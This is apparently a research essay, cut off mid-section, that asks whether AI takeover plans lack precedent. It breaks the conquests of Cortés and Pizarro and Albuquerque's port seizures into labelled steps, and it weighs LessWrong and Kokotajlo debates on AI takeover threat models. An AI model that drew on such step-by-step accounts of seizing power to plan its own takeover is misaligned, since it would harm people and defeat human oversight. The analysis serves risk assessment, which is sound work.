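# Conquests, Coups and Corporate Takeovers as Chains of Familiar Steps, and What They Imply for AI Takeover Plans

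## The claim that AI takeover plans have no precedent, and how history can test it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over human affairs, against the will of the people who held it before. Discussion of the danger now mostly concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine much smarter than people, built by anything like these methods, would kill everyone, and they tell a story of how it might do so.

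One doubt about AI takeover is whether an AI could plan it, whatever its aims. A language model learns from what people have written, and nobody has written down a tested plan for overthrowing humanity. The no-precedent claim, as this report calls it, is that plans for an AI catastrophe resemble nothing in a model's training data, so a model could not produce a workable one.

The claim that AI takeover plans have no precedent is partly about machines, which only work on machines can settle, and partly about how closely a successful plan has to resemble earlier ones. History is relevant to the second part because people have seized power many times, sometimes with a result nobody had seen before. A historian can break such a seizure into steps, each a move that makes sense by itself, such as winning over a rival's commander. The chain is the ordered series of steps from the starting position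 to control. If a chain without precedent turns out to consist of steps with many precedents, then the novelty of an AI takeover as a whole is weak evidence that its steps have no precedent.

### The argument from missing examples

A reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's book made the sceptical case on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. The reader argued that language models can learn from a huge store of text, and that a chess program can generate its own data by playing against itself, because the rules settle at once whether a game ended in checkmate. The reader saw no equivalent for a "real-world goal", where the possible moves include any action at all and any counter-action by anyone else. No large collection of such strategies exists to learn from. Trying them out in the world would be hopelessly slow, if it was possible at all, and simulating them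 would require a model of the world that could predict what each action leads to. Whether a machine can have such a model is the point in dispute. The reader added that a chess engine will never generate a plan to hire someone to drug its opponent, because such moves lie outside the domain in which it learned, not because it lacks intelligence.

Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

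1. Taking over from humanity is an open-ended goal. No rules limit the moves, and no quick check shows whether a move was a good one.
2. A system built by current methods can produce workable plans for such a goal only after learning from a very large number of examples.
3. The written record does not supply the examples, because nothing in it resembles a plan for an AI takeover. (History can test this premise.)
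4. Trials in the real world cannot supply them, because they are too slow, too costly or impossible.
5. Simulated trials cannot supply them, because simulation presupposes a model of the world that is already good enough to plan with.
6. So a system built by current methods cannot produce a workable takeover plan.

Premise 3 has a weaker and a stronger version. The forum reader wrote that there is no "massive corpus" of strategies, which could still be true if there were a few thousand examples. The comparison with the chess engine suggests the stronger version, that there are no examples of the relevant kind of move at all.

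The main reply on the forum was that the written record is full of plans. A model has access, at least in principle, to everything people have written down, including histories, fiction, and long arguments about why particular plans in them worked or failed. The respondent also argued that any plan a person could devise without running groundbreaking experiments is either in that text or implied by it. Another participant responded to the chess comparison by saying that a language model's domain is all online writing, which now includes the trick of drugging the opponent because the reader had just posted it.

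That reply relies heavily on the phrase "implied by", but something can be implied and still be hard to find, as proofs in geometry were even though they all follow from the axioms.

The reader answered that history offers too few cases to learn from. Language models learn from something like a quadrillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), by the reader's estimate, and each token is a chance to test a prediction and correct the model. A system that learned to output plans in the same way would need about a quadrillion historical cases, more than all the events that anyone has ever documented. Experiments would be too slow to supply the rest. The reader's example was running a company on a given business plan for three months and seeing how much money it made. Even with a million companies running at a time, a quadrillion such trials would take 250 million years. The reader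 would change their mind given evidence that AI systems were reaching the same quality with ever less data, with no sign of levelling off.

The arithmetic is fine, but it seems to use the wrong unit, because it treats a whole historical case as the counterpart of a single token. A model that reads an account of a conspiracy makes a prediction at every word, including the words that report what the conspirators expected and what happened to them instead, so one case contains many thousands of small lessons. Lessons from business, war and family quarrels may also transfer between those areas. The real disagreement is about how much they transfer, and the reader had good reason to be pessimistic, because people learn language from far less text than models do, which suggests that the two learn differently. For the same reason, a conqueror who managed with three or four examples does not prove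 that a language model could.

### Habits and world models

Premise 2 is much more plausible for some kinds of planning than for others. A commander who takes a hostage because his predecessors always did is acting from learned habit. He repeats a response that worked or was common before, without predicting its result this time. Another commander expects this particular ruler's generals to hold back as long as the ruler is alive. He has a world model, an internal representation that predicts what will follow from an action. If he then works out what the generals would do if the ruler died or a rival claimant appeared, and compares the answers to choose his course, he is using counterfactual simulation. This means he uses a world model to work out the results of actions not yet taken, some of which may never have been tried by anyone.

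An AI that acts from habit needs a precedent for nearly its whole response. An AI that uses simulation instead needs to know how generals, allies and frightened subjects tend to behave, and the historical record contains a great deal about that even where it lacks the whole plan. The claim that AI takeover plans have no precedent is therefore strongest against an AI that has only habits.

In premise 5, the forum reader objects that assuming a world model assumes what needs proving. When the respondent asked what an army of geniuses could devise with all recorded information and subjective millennia to think, the reader fairly answered that this took the superintelligence for granted. But the premise treats a world model as something that a system has in full or not at all. A partial one could arise as a by-product of predicting text, since a system that has some idea of how sieges go can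 more easily predict the next sentence in the story of a siege. Experiments are needed to find out whether this has happened and how well such a model serves for planning. Historical documents cannot settle either question, and they seldom even reveal whether a given conqueror was simulating outcomes or following habit.

The dispute has since shifted towards the chain of steps. In September 2026, Ruthenis doubted in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that the current kind of AI could kill everyone, even after automating its own improvement. Ruthenis accepted that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, but called the result "conceptually stale" because it was built, extremely laboriously, from known pieces. One commenter replied that Ruthenis had not shown that causing human extinction takes conceptually novel work. Another thought it obviously does,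 because inventing technology and superhuman persuasion are both novel. A third asked why a takeover should need new concepts when individual humans, each with one body and one mind, "have basically taken over the world many times".

Ruthenis then conceded that a takeover might not need true creativity, but said it does need competence at long-term strategy and at staying on course. Ruthenis expected systems of the current kind to fall short there and cause a disaster that people would detect and fight. On this view, the steps may all be old, and the difficulty lies in combining them and adjusting them as others respond. If Ruthenis is right that the pieces in the mathematical example were familiar, then a machine combined them into something unprecedented, on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve despite a million-dollar prize. But the example doesn't show that a machine could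 adjust a plan as people resist it, because a proof doesn't change while its author checks it.

### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

The best-known attempt to use history in this debate predates the dispute about training data and addresses a different claim. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) responded to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He named Katja Grace and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as two people who had made claims of this sort. If they were right, an AI would have to start with the resources of a great power or grow far faster than everyone around it.

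Kokotajlo's counterexamples were Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513 to shut out other traders. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon. Kokotajlo concluded from the three cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, has only a moderate lead in technology and cunning, knows little about the place at first and is divided internally. He therefore considered an AI takeover in mildly favourable circumstances less implausible than many people supposed.

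Kokotajlo thought technology helped explain the conquests but doubted that it was enough. He did not think 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and sailed away, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did. He thought they would have lacked strategic and diplomatic skill, which he attributed to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro had presumably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast.

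Sceptics can use this point, because if experience made the difference, an AI is badly placed. Kokotajlo conceded that presumably no AI would have experience of world takeover, but suggested that greater intelligence might make up for this. He added that if he was wrong, and the conquerors had no such advantage in skill or experience, his conclusion was stronger, because they had won without it. That is true with respect to the size of the force. For the no-precedent claim, it remains an open question whether reading can replace experience, and there is little on this in the essay. In a later comment he gave the example of Japan, which escaped conquest. The Dutch had told its government about Commodore Perry's American fleet before it arrived in the 1850s. Reports had apparently substituted for contact, though he did not think this was the main reason Japan escaped.

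Critics of the essay mostly disputed its account of what caused the conquests. Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases had destroyed the American empires' capacity to resist, so the cases showed little about strategy. Kokotajlo replied that even after losing nine-tenths of their population, the empires would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, and that taking ports, as Afonso did, is a lesser feat than taking an empire. Kokotajlo first added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading several histories. A version of the objection also applies directly to the test of premise 3. If an epidemic or a better weapon decided a conquest, it hardly matters whether the conqueror's steps were familiar, since quite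 different steps might also have succeeded.

The essay also includes no failed attempts. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June of the same year, Kokotajlo said that each victory in a conquest brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to beat everybody at once. A listener asked whether any would-be conquistadors had failed. Kokotajlo thought that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas and starved, and that there had probably been failed attempts on India. The useful comparison for a conquistador who captured an emperor is somebody who took much the same steps and lost, rather than a party that starved in a forest.

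### Labelling the steps

The test uses six seizures or attempted seizures of power: Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, the East India Company in Bengal, the CIA in Iran and Guatemala, the South Korean generals of 1979 and 1980, and Porsche's bid for Volkswagen. Each should be paired with an attempt that used much the same steps but had the opposite result. The South Korean generals, for example, are paired with the country's failed self-coup of 2024, in which a leader already in office tried to seize unlawful powers. These six famous episodes are not a random sample, so counting their steps cannot give a rate for seizures of power in general.

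Each step in a chain gets one of four labels, depending on what the evidence shows about transmission. Transmission means how the actor learned of an earlier example, whether through experience, talk or writing.

- *Copied*: documents show that the actor knew of a particular earlier example and drew on it.
- *Standard practice*: people in the actor's position did this routinely, so that nobody needed a particular example. Portuguese commanders building a fort beside a captured port would qualify.
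- *Earlier parallel*: somebody had done it before, but there is no sign that the actor knew.
- *New*: no earlier example has come to light.

A step under any of the first three labels is a precedented step, meaning that somebody had carried out a step of that kind before the case in question. The label "copied" deliberately requires strong evidence. Kokotajlo writes that Pizarro "presumably" learned from Cortés, but his only evidence is that their strategies were similar, which would justify only the label "earlier parallel". Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk gave better evidence, noting that Pizarro was in the Americas during the conquest of Mexico and was illiterate, so whatever he knew of it he had heard from others.

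The labels mean something slightly different for a language model. A model may have read about a parallel that the historical actor never heard of, so the distinction between "copied" and "earlier parallel" matters less for the model than for him. But a model has no access to what soldiers passed on only by word of mouth. Steps labelled "standard practice" are the most likely to be missing from what it has read, because people often don't write down what everyone around them knows how to do.

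If the decisive steps in a chain were new, that would support premise 3. If they had precedents, the strong form of the premise would fail, and the sceptic would have to argue from the number of examples or the skill of combining them instead. The matched attempts are relevant to that skill, because where familiar steps succeeded in one attempt and failed in another, knowing the steps was not enough.

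### How finely to describe a step

All of this depends on the grain of description, which is how finely one describes a step. The seizure of a ruler during talks, for example, can be described at three levels of detail.

1. An invader captured the enemy's leader.
2. A small foreign force professed peace, obtained a meeting with a ruler, took him captive and then gave orders through him.
3. In 1532, 168 Spaniards met the Inca emperor just after he had defeated his brother in a civil war, killed his retinue in an ambush with gunfire, and held him while his other troops in the area backed away.

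Only the second description makes the no-precedent claim depend on evidence. The claim always fails under the first, which is so coarse that any long history of war contains a precedent for every step, and always holds under the third, which is so detailed that no earlier event could match it. At the second level, there is a relevant case. Cortés had asked for an audience with Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, seized him in his own palace and ruled through him for a time. That made Moctezuma a client ruler, one whom an outside power installs or keeps in office and who depends on it. The step therefore had a precedent by 1532, and we can then ask whether Pizarro knew of it.

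Even the second level is unstable. If the description also says that the captors ambushed the ruler's retinue at the meeting, Cortés's case no longer fits, because Moctezuma had already received him in the capital. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually get it by adding or removing a detail.

The description of a step should include the move, the person or body it was aimed at, and the reason it could work, but leave out names, dates and exact numbers. It should be settled before the search for precedents begins, and the matched attempt should be described in the same way. If the success and the failure both fit the description, it has left out whatever made the difference, and that detail is worth finding. If one more detail would change a label, that detail should appear next to the label so that readers who prefer a more specific description can see its effect. The same rules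 have to apply to AI scenarios, because any step becomes new if the description specifies that the actor is a machine, and any step has precedents throughout political history if it is described only as "gaining influence".

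## Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to Kokotajlo's summary. Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Aztec empire, fell in August 1521. The force that won the war was much larger than the 500 men who made the conquest famous. The historian Matthew Restall recounted the soldiers for his book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, and a 2018 review in The New York Review of Books gives his figures. About 250 Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519. Ships kept arriving, and between 2,600 and 3,000 Spaniards landed during the war, of whom roughly two-thirds died. The 980 Spaniards in the city on the day it fell made up about one in 200 of the soldiers on their side. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall estimates that the whole attacking army was four to five times as large as the defending one.

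Much of the story comes from Cortés's letters to King Charles, which he wrote to get himself out of trouble. Elliott (1986), in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V*, calls the first letter from Mexico "a brilliant piece of special pleading". It is therefore uncertain whether Cortés took some of the steps below, let alone where he learned them.

### The break with the governor of Cuba

Cortés sailed as the agent of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. His instructions of October 1518 allowed him to explore, trade and look for Christians held captive in Yucatán, but not to settle. He secured a clause that let him handle unforeseen emergencies as the service of God and the Crown required. He then hurried away before Velázquez could receive royal authority to settle the new lands himself. From then on Cortés behaved as though he answered only to the Crown because, according to Elliott, he expected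 the king to forgive disobedience that brought in an empire.

In general terms, the step is that a subordinate goes over his superior's head to the sovereign and relies on success to excuse him. Velázquez was doing something very similar. He was only the deputy of Diego Colón, Columbus's son and the hereditary admiral of the Indies, and he wanted to conquer in his own right. So he sent two agents to court to ask for a licence, and he got approval for his 1518 expedition from royal representatives on Hispaniola who did not answer to Colón. Cortés had been Velázquez's secretary and could hardly have missed this. But Elliott does not show that Cortés took the idea from him, so the label is *earlier parallel*. Even that parallel is somewhat weak, because Velázquez asked for permission before he acted and Cortés asked afterwards.

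Cortés next gave his disobedience a legal form. Some of the expedition's leaders were loyal to Velázquez and demanded a return to Cuba. Cortés pretended to agree, and the soldiers, who had been hoping for gold and land, demanded to stay. Under the *Siete Partidas*, a thirteenth-century Castilian law code, only the demand of all the good men of the land could set the laws aside. The soldiers were the only people on the beach who could fill that role. They declared themselves a town, Villa Rica de la Vera Cruz, and appointed a council, which treated Velázquez's instructions as void and made Cortés chief magistrate and captain of the royal army. *Pro comund de todos. Veracruz 1519* (Vélez 2019) also interprets the founding as a legal strategy for breaking with Velázquez and tying the new town to the Crown.

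Founding a town was *standard practice*. Using a town council to get rid of a superior was rarer, but settlers under Vasco Núñez de Balboa had done it at Darién, on the isthmus of Panama, where they formed a council and turned away a Crown-licensed governor. *Aproximación histórica a los inicios del caudillismo*, a Spanish study of the two commanders, finds that some of Balboa's actions at Darién influenced Cortés. If so, the step was *copied*, but without a document in which Cortés or a companion refers to Darién, *earlier parallel* is the safer label. The legal doctrine, however, was in a book, and Cortés had worked as a notary, so this is the part of the chain he is most likely to have learned from writing.

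Cortés used the same device again in December 1521, when a royal official named Cristóbal de Tapia arrived to take over the government. Cortés avoided meeting him, quickly founded another town, and had the representatives of all the towns receive Tapia with the traditional Castilian formula for obeying an order without carrying it out. Elliott suspects a bribe as well. In 1524 Cristóbal de Olid, whom Cortés had sent to occupy Honduras, disavowed him at Velázquez's urging, just as Cortés had disavowed Velázquez.

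### Interpreters and allies

Looking for interpreters was standard practice. *Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Tradii's short summary of Restall's earlier work, lists it among the things that conquistadors generally did and then presented to the Crown as signs of unusual initiative. Cortés had several interpreters, including Malintzin, an enslaved teenager who spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. He could plan to look for someone like her, but he couldn't count on finding her.

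Exploiting local rivalries is on the same list. Columbus had found an ally on Hispaniola in Guacanagarí. *Old World Princes And New World Potentates* examines how the Spanish portrayed him, Moctezuma and other New World leaders. In Mexico, Cortés allied first with the Totonacs near the coast and then, after some fighting, with Tlaxcala, a highland state that the Aztecs had never conquered. If the step is described as "a small foreign force joins one local power against another", it was standard practice by 1519. It looks much less ordinary if the description adds that the ally supplies nearly the whole army.

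It is also unclear whether that addition was the Spaniards' step or the Tlaxcalans'. Restall believes that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan, and in the 2021 edition of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* he criticised his own earlier phrase "native allies". *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reports that he now finds the phrase too centred on the Spanish, since local leaders often forged the alliances themselves. For the Tlaxcalans, the step was to recruit dangerous strangers for an existing war. But this account has gaps too. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books asks where the Tlaxcalan warriors were during the many months that the Spaniards spent as guests in the enemy's capital.

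### Cholula

On the way to Tenochtitlan, the army detoured to the city of Cholula, where it massacred the local lords. Cortés told the king that he had struck first to stop treachery. A massacre on those grounds had a Caribbean precedent. In 1503 Nicolás de Ovando, the governor of Hispaniola, heard rumours of a revolt in Xaragua, in the west of the island. According to ICT, an Indigenous news outlet, he arranged a meeting with Xaragua's ruler, Anacaona, who had earlier welcomed Columbus's brother. Ovando's men then killed the lords who had gathered there.

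Cortés arrived on Hispaniola in 1504, when the killings were recent news, so he very probably heard about them. Cholula therefore counts as an *earlier parallel*, with word of mouth as the likely route of transmission.

Restall doubts that Cortés decided on the massacre at Cholula. Cañizares-Esguerra's review of Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* summarizes the alternative account, in which Cholula had recently left its alliance with Tlaxcala and joined the Aztecs, and the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre as punishment. This explains the detour to Cholula, which otherwise made little sense for an army heading to the capital. If this account is right, the step should be described as an alliance punishing a member that defected, and Xaragua is not its precedent.

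### The capture of Moctezuma

The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519. In the traditional account, they took the emperor captive six days later and ruled through him.

The Spanish in the Caribbean had captured rulers before. According to a chronicle translated by Vassar College, the captain Alonso de Hojeda and fifty men held a fort on Hispaniola through a thirty-day siege by Caonabo, the lord of the region, and Hojeda later took him prisoner. The chronicler reports a rumour that Hojeda had broken his assurances to Caonabo, but adds that Caonabo may have misunderstood them. He says the capture led to the subjugation of the whole island. But Caonabo's brother first revolted, raising more than 7,000 men in the hope of seizing Christians to exchange for the prisoners, and Hojeda beat him with fewer than 300 men and a cavalry charge. Anyone who knew the story could have learned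 that capturing a ruler might provoke his people instead of paralysing them.

Caonabo's case is a good precedent for capturing a ruler under cover of negotiation, but not for governing through him as a client. The Spanish put Caonabo on a ship to Spain, and he died at sea. If Cortés really ran an empire by giving orders through its captive emperor, that part of the step is *new* compared with these Caribbean examples, and this is the only step in the chain to which that label applies.

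Restall thinks the Spaniards were in Moctezuma's power for most of their 235 days in the city, and concludes that they took him prisoner only when war was already close. No document that any of their captains wrote there survives. This is odd because they were in rebellion against their governor and needed a written record, and even odder because their leader was a former notary. Moctezuma went on governing, and the Spaniards moved around under escort. When Cortés marched to the coast in 1520, Aztec troops went with him but took no part in the fighting, which suggests they were there as guards.

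Restall's explanation of why Moctezuma let the Spaniards in is shakier. He proposes that the emperor, who kept a zoo and botanical gardens, was collecting them. Cañizares-Esguerra accepts this, but the reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks it stretches the evidence. The reviewer's more serious complaint is that Restall's book passes over the testimony of several soldiers, including witnesses against Cortés at an official inquiry in 1526, that Moctezuma had accepted some kind of vassalage to the Spanish king. Their agreement is some evidence that he did, but weaker than it might be, because every Spaniard with a share in the spoils stood to gain if the war counted as a lawful one against rebels. Recent scholarship leans towards Restall on this point. The foreword to *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (Huber and Schwaller 2025) describes the surrender of power as an idea that Cortés constructed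 and nearly all Spanish accounts took up. Elliott had already noticed that parts of the speeches in which Moctezuma supposedly submits sound far too Christian for an Aztec.

The no-precedent claim depends less than one might expect on whether the story is true. Later conquerors, including Pizarro, could learn from the story of a captive emperor who gave orders for the Spanish even if Cortés had embellished it. But a planner who relies on the story without checking it may expect too much from seizing a ruler.

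### Narváez and the siege

In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with an army twice the size of Cortés's own. Cortés left part of his force in Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast, and defeated and captured Narváez on 27 May. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés then took the survivors into his own army.

Fighting a rival band of Spaniards was *standard practice*. Elliott writes that such conflicts were all too common, and the judges at Santo Domingo had sent an official to stop this one, but Narváez arrested him. Enlisting the beaten side's men has an *earlier parallel* in the same expedition. The year before, Cortés had used the prospect of gold and land to win soldiers away from Velázquez's friends.

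While Cortés was away winning this victory, his men in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and set off an uprising that nearly ruined him. Either the Spaniards or his own people killed Moctezuma, and on 30 June the Spaniards fled the city with heavy losses.

They returned in 1521 and besieged the city. Cortés had thirteen brigantines built for the lake around it. In the follow-up *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo checked his essay against a long history of the conquest. The small fleet surprised him, and he judged it extremely important and possibly necessary. The step has an *earlier parallel* at Constantinople in 1453, where the Ottomans dragged ships overland into the harbour to get around its defences. The parallel fails if the step is defined as building ships for an inland lake.

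The brigantines were only part of the final siege. Leading families in Texcoco, a city on the lake, changed sides and allied with Tlaxcala. Restall treats the siege as a war among Nahuatl-speaking powers that the Spanish captains did not control.

### Standard procedure or careful design

Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that very little of this was original. Over at least a century of expansion, the Spanish and Portuguese had developed techniques that included finding an interpreter and an ally, displaying violence, and seizing the local ruler in public. In Tradii's summary, dozens of conquistadors had established the pattern, and Cortés and Pizarro happened to run into the richest empires.

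One early reviewer thought Restall was trying too hard to make Cortés ordinary, and that a plain recital of the events suggested otherwise. Another, in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, complained that Restall underrated cavalry and the fighting quality of the conquistadors. Dyck nonetheless thinks the book has aged well, and cites a newer history by Stefan Rinke. Rinke grants Cortés charisma and a talent for organisation but calls him a "typical representative" of the minor nobles seeking their fortune in the Americas.

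Elliott portrays Cortés differently. In Elliott's account, Cortés learned on Easter Sunday 1519 that a great ruler lived inland, and from then on his single aim was to reach Moctezuma and bring him to accept the Spanish Crown as overlord. Elliott calls the campaign hazardous but carefully calculated. He also thinks Cortés had learned from the Caribbean islands, which captains seeking gold and slaves had devastated, that a conquest would last only if settlement followed. Drawing that lesson took more than a learned habit, because it required some idea of why the earlier conquests had gone wrong and how they could have turned out differently.

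The two historians disagree less than it seems about the steps, and mainly about how much control Cortés had. A careful plan can consist entirely of standard procedures. If Cortés's plan did, premise 3 of the sceptic's argument is doubtful, because the written and spoken record would have contained nearly everything he needed. *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés* (Restall, 2016) disputes the assumptions that Cortés was exceptional and that he was the master of events. If he was not the master of events, Tenochtitlan fell because many parties pursued their own plans at once, and its fall is weak evidence that any one planner could have put the chain of steps together.

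The evidence that Cortés planned his moves in advance is much better for his dealings with the Spanish authorities than for his dealings with the Mexica. Velázquez's instructions and the later royal decrees, which exist independently of Cortés's letters, fit a plan to break away from Velázquez, found a town, send the king gold and ask for approval afterwards. Cortés's intentions for Moctezuma are known mainly from his own account, which he wrote after the event, when he had every reason to present what happened as planned.

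Cortés clearly improvised other parts. He can't have planned on Narváez's army, and the siege became necessary only because he had lost the city. He seems to have destroyed his ships in 1519 in response to a plot among Velázquez's supporters, who wanted to warn Cuba that he was appealing to the king. Destroying the ships cut the link with Cuba and gave him their crews as extra soldiers.

Cortés was also lucky. One of the two envoys carrying the gold to Spain disobeyed orders and stopped at his estate in Cuba, where he showed off the treasure. Velázquez heard and sent two ships after them, but the envoys' pilot escaped by a new route through the Bahamas. Officials in Seville impounded the gold. Charles, who was about to leave for Germany, put off his decision but declined to declare Cortés a rebel. He confirmed Cortés as governor only in October 1522, by which time the bishop who had protected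 Velázquez at court no longer had a say in the case. For more than three years, a hostile decree could have made Cortés an outlaw, and his only means of preventing one was to keep winning and sending gold.

### Smallpox, and the Indian Ocean without it

The main rival explanation is disease, which Matthew Barnett argued for in response to Kokotajlo. Smallpox was raging in Cuba while Velázquez prepared Narváez's expedition early in 1520, and it reached the Aztecs later that year. By then Cortés had founded Veracruz, allied with Tlaxcala and spent months in the capital. Smallpox therefore cannot explain those steps, though it can help explain the later siege.

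In his follow-up, Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent. He points out that smallpox also killed Tlaxcalans, including some of their leaders, and that the successor to the Aztec ruler it killed seemed just as competent. But he was reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century history, the version that Dyck says the field is trying to leave behind. One of Kokotajlo's reasons is that Cortés ruled all of Mexico for several months before the epidemic, which Restall denies.

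Barnett added that an epidemic breaks a chain of command for reasons besides the number of deaths. People who don't know its cause look for someone to blame, the survivors are sick or nursing others, and the crops go untended. He also cited a death toll of about 40 per cent for the Aztecs, well below the 90 per cent that most versions of the argument use. The larger figure is the fall in population over the first eighty years of Spanish occupation.

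Why the Spaniards ended up in charge is a separate question from why the city fell. Tlaxcala and Texcoco had supplied most of the army and were, according to The New York Review of Books, the real victors. Aztec nobles were still governing Mexico City, under a Spanish viceroy, in 1620. But as the native population collapsed, settlers and enslaved Africans took its place, and the old nobility lost its importance. The epidemics may therefore explain lasting Spanish control better than they explain the fall of the city. If control is the final step, as it is in an AI takeover, then in Mexico that step owed a lot to epidemics that nobody planned.

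Kokotajlo's third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, had no epidemic to help him, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as the Portuguese. Among other places, he took Malacca, a city-state with a much larger population and army than his own. Seizing and fortifying ports was standard practice for the Portuguese, so he too won with familiar steps.

One commenter thought Kokotajlo understated the role of technology in this case, especially sailing technology. Monsoon winds blow one way across the Indian Ocean for half the year and the other way for the rest, so merchants sailed with the wind on a predictable yearly circuit. A few well-placed ports, and a fleet able to take them, therefore mattered far more than one would expect from the number of soldiers. Another commenter described the Portuguese as a very minor power in India, with weak holdings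 in East Africa and nothing of note in Japan or China. This supports Barnett's objection that ports are a lesser prize than an empire.

Barnett argued that Europeans' failure to conquer most of Africa before the late nineteenth century supported the disease theory, since Africans had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo replied that if tropical illness kept Europeans out, Africa was not a fair test of their skill and weapons.

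### Montejo in Yucatán

Francisco de Montejo, the envoy who stopped at his estate in Cuba, made the matched attempt. He had served in Cortés's expedition for only its first three months ashore, and had led the faction loyal to Velázquez until Cortés won him over. He sailed for Spain on 26 July 1519, so he saw the founding of Veracruz but missed Tlaxcala, Moctezuma's capture and the siege. He could have read about the march and the capture in Cortés's account, which a printer in Seville published in 1522.

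Montejo's own conquest, of the Maya in Yucatán, took more than two decades, compared with a little over two years in Mexico, and even then Spanish control was incomplete. The dates, 1526 to 1550, come from the title of John Chuchiak's chapter on the native auxiliaries who fought for the Spanish there, in *Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2010). Using native auxiliaries was the most important Spanish technique, and Montejo used it too, so its absence does not explain his difficulties.

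The most likely difference is the kind of state the steps were used against. A commenter on Kokotajlo's follow-up argued that Cortés and Pizarro brought down new and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies, whereas the Maya were already fragmented and therefore more resilient. Yucatán had no emperor or capital whose capture could end the war, so the Spanish had to conquer its small states one at a time. A step described only as "seize the ruler" or "ally with the ruler's enemies" leaves out the condition that made it decisive in Mexico, where one city held power over many others that wanted to be rid of it.

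Disease probably doesn't explain why the last independent Maya city held out until 1697, since the Maya had no more immunity than the Aztecs. Not knowing the steps doesn't seem to have been the problem either, since Cortés knew them better than anyone. Yet when he marched into Honduras in 1524 to deal with Olid, he came back so thin and weak that people had trouble recognising him. While he was gone, his followers and his enemies had fought a virtual civil war in Mexico.

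## Pizarro in Peru, 1532 to 1533

In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured an emperor with a small force, as Cortés had done in Mexico. Pizarro had ample opportunity to learn from Cortés, since he was already in the Americas during the Mexican war and the two men were distant cousins. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) treats the second capture as a deliberate copy of the first, but other historians trace it to quite different origins, and Pizarro left no account of his own. If Diamond is right, the central step in Peru should be labelled *copied*, and the remaining question is whether the story reached Pizarro through books or through talk.

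Two of Pizarro's secretaries wrote accounts of the conquest for the Spanish court. Xeres's *A True Account of the Province of Cuzco* (1534) covers the expedition through the capture and execution of the Inca emperor, Atahualpa. Pedro Sancho's *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* (translated 1917) also describes the execution, then follows the march towards Cuzco, the Inca capital. Sancho's translator warns that Pizarro inspired this second account to regain the favour of Emperor Charles V, and that it contains numerous untruths.

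### The licence and the march down the coast

Pizarro spent about three years exploring the coast south of Panama and lost most of his men. He then went to Spain for a licence, which was standard practice, although Cortés had gone to war first and asked permission afterwards. The contract, dated 26 July 1529, gave Pizarro the right to conquer two hundred leagues of coast and made him governor for life.

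Pizarro then broke the terms of his agreement with the Crown. According to Covey's *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, he sailed from Spain without permission and with too few men, recruited the wrong sort of men in Panama, and left for Peru after the agreed date. The Crown wanted several coastal settlements that would produce revenue, but Pizarro founded only one before going into the mountains. Covey thinks Pizarro's unlikely success there made the Crown more willing to forgive him. Cortés had earlier relied on success to excuse his own disobedience. He was also in Spain around the time Pizarro was negotiating, but there is no sign that Pizarro got the idea from him.

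Taking interpreters was *standard practice* again. On the earlier voyages Pizarro's pilot had carried off six people so that they would learn Spanish, and Pizarro took two more from Tumbez, a coastal town under Inca rule. Xeres's Victorian translator writes that those two spoke "execrable Spanish and worse Quichua", so the emperor may have heard a poor translation when a friar preached to him through an interpreter.

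The march down the coast in 1531 and 1532 is much less famous than Cajamarca, but it shows more about where Pizarro's methods came from. At Coaque, his first large town, he seized the local lord. On the island of Puná he arrested the chief and three of his sons after a report that they were about to attack, fought the islanders for twenty days, and then freed the chief so that he could resettle the island. In the Chira valley he accused two chiefs of a conspiracy. He burned one of them, along with leading men from both provinces, and spared the other because otherwise, Xeres explains, both provinces "would remain without a head". Pizarro put the survivor in charge of the dead man's people as well as his own and warned him that any further treason would be his ruin.

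Before Pizarro met Atahualpa, he had captured rulers, executed one and governed through another. If Xeres reports the reasoning correctly, Pizarro also had a view of what would happen to a province that lost its chief, which suggests he was not just following a learned habit.

### The war between the brothers

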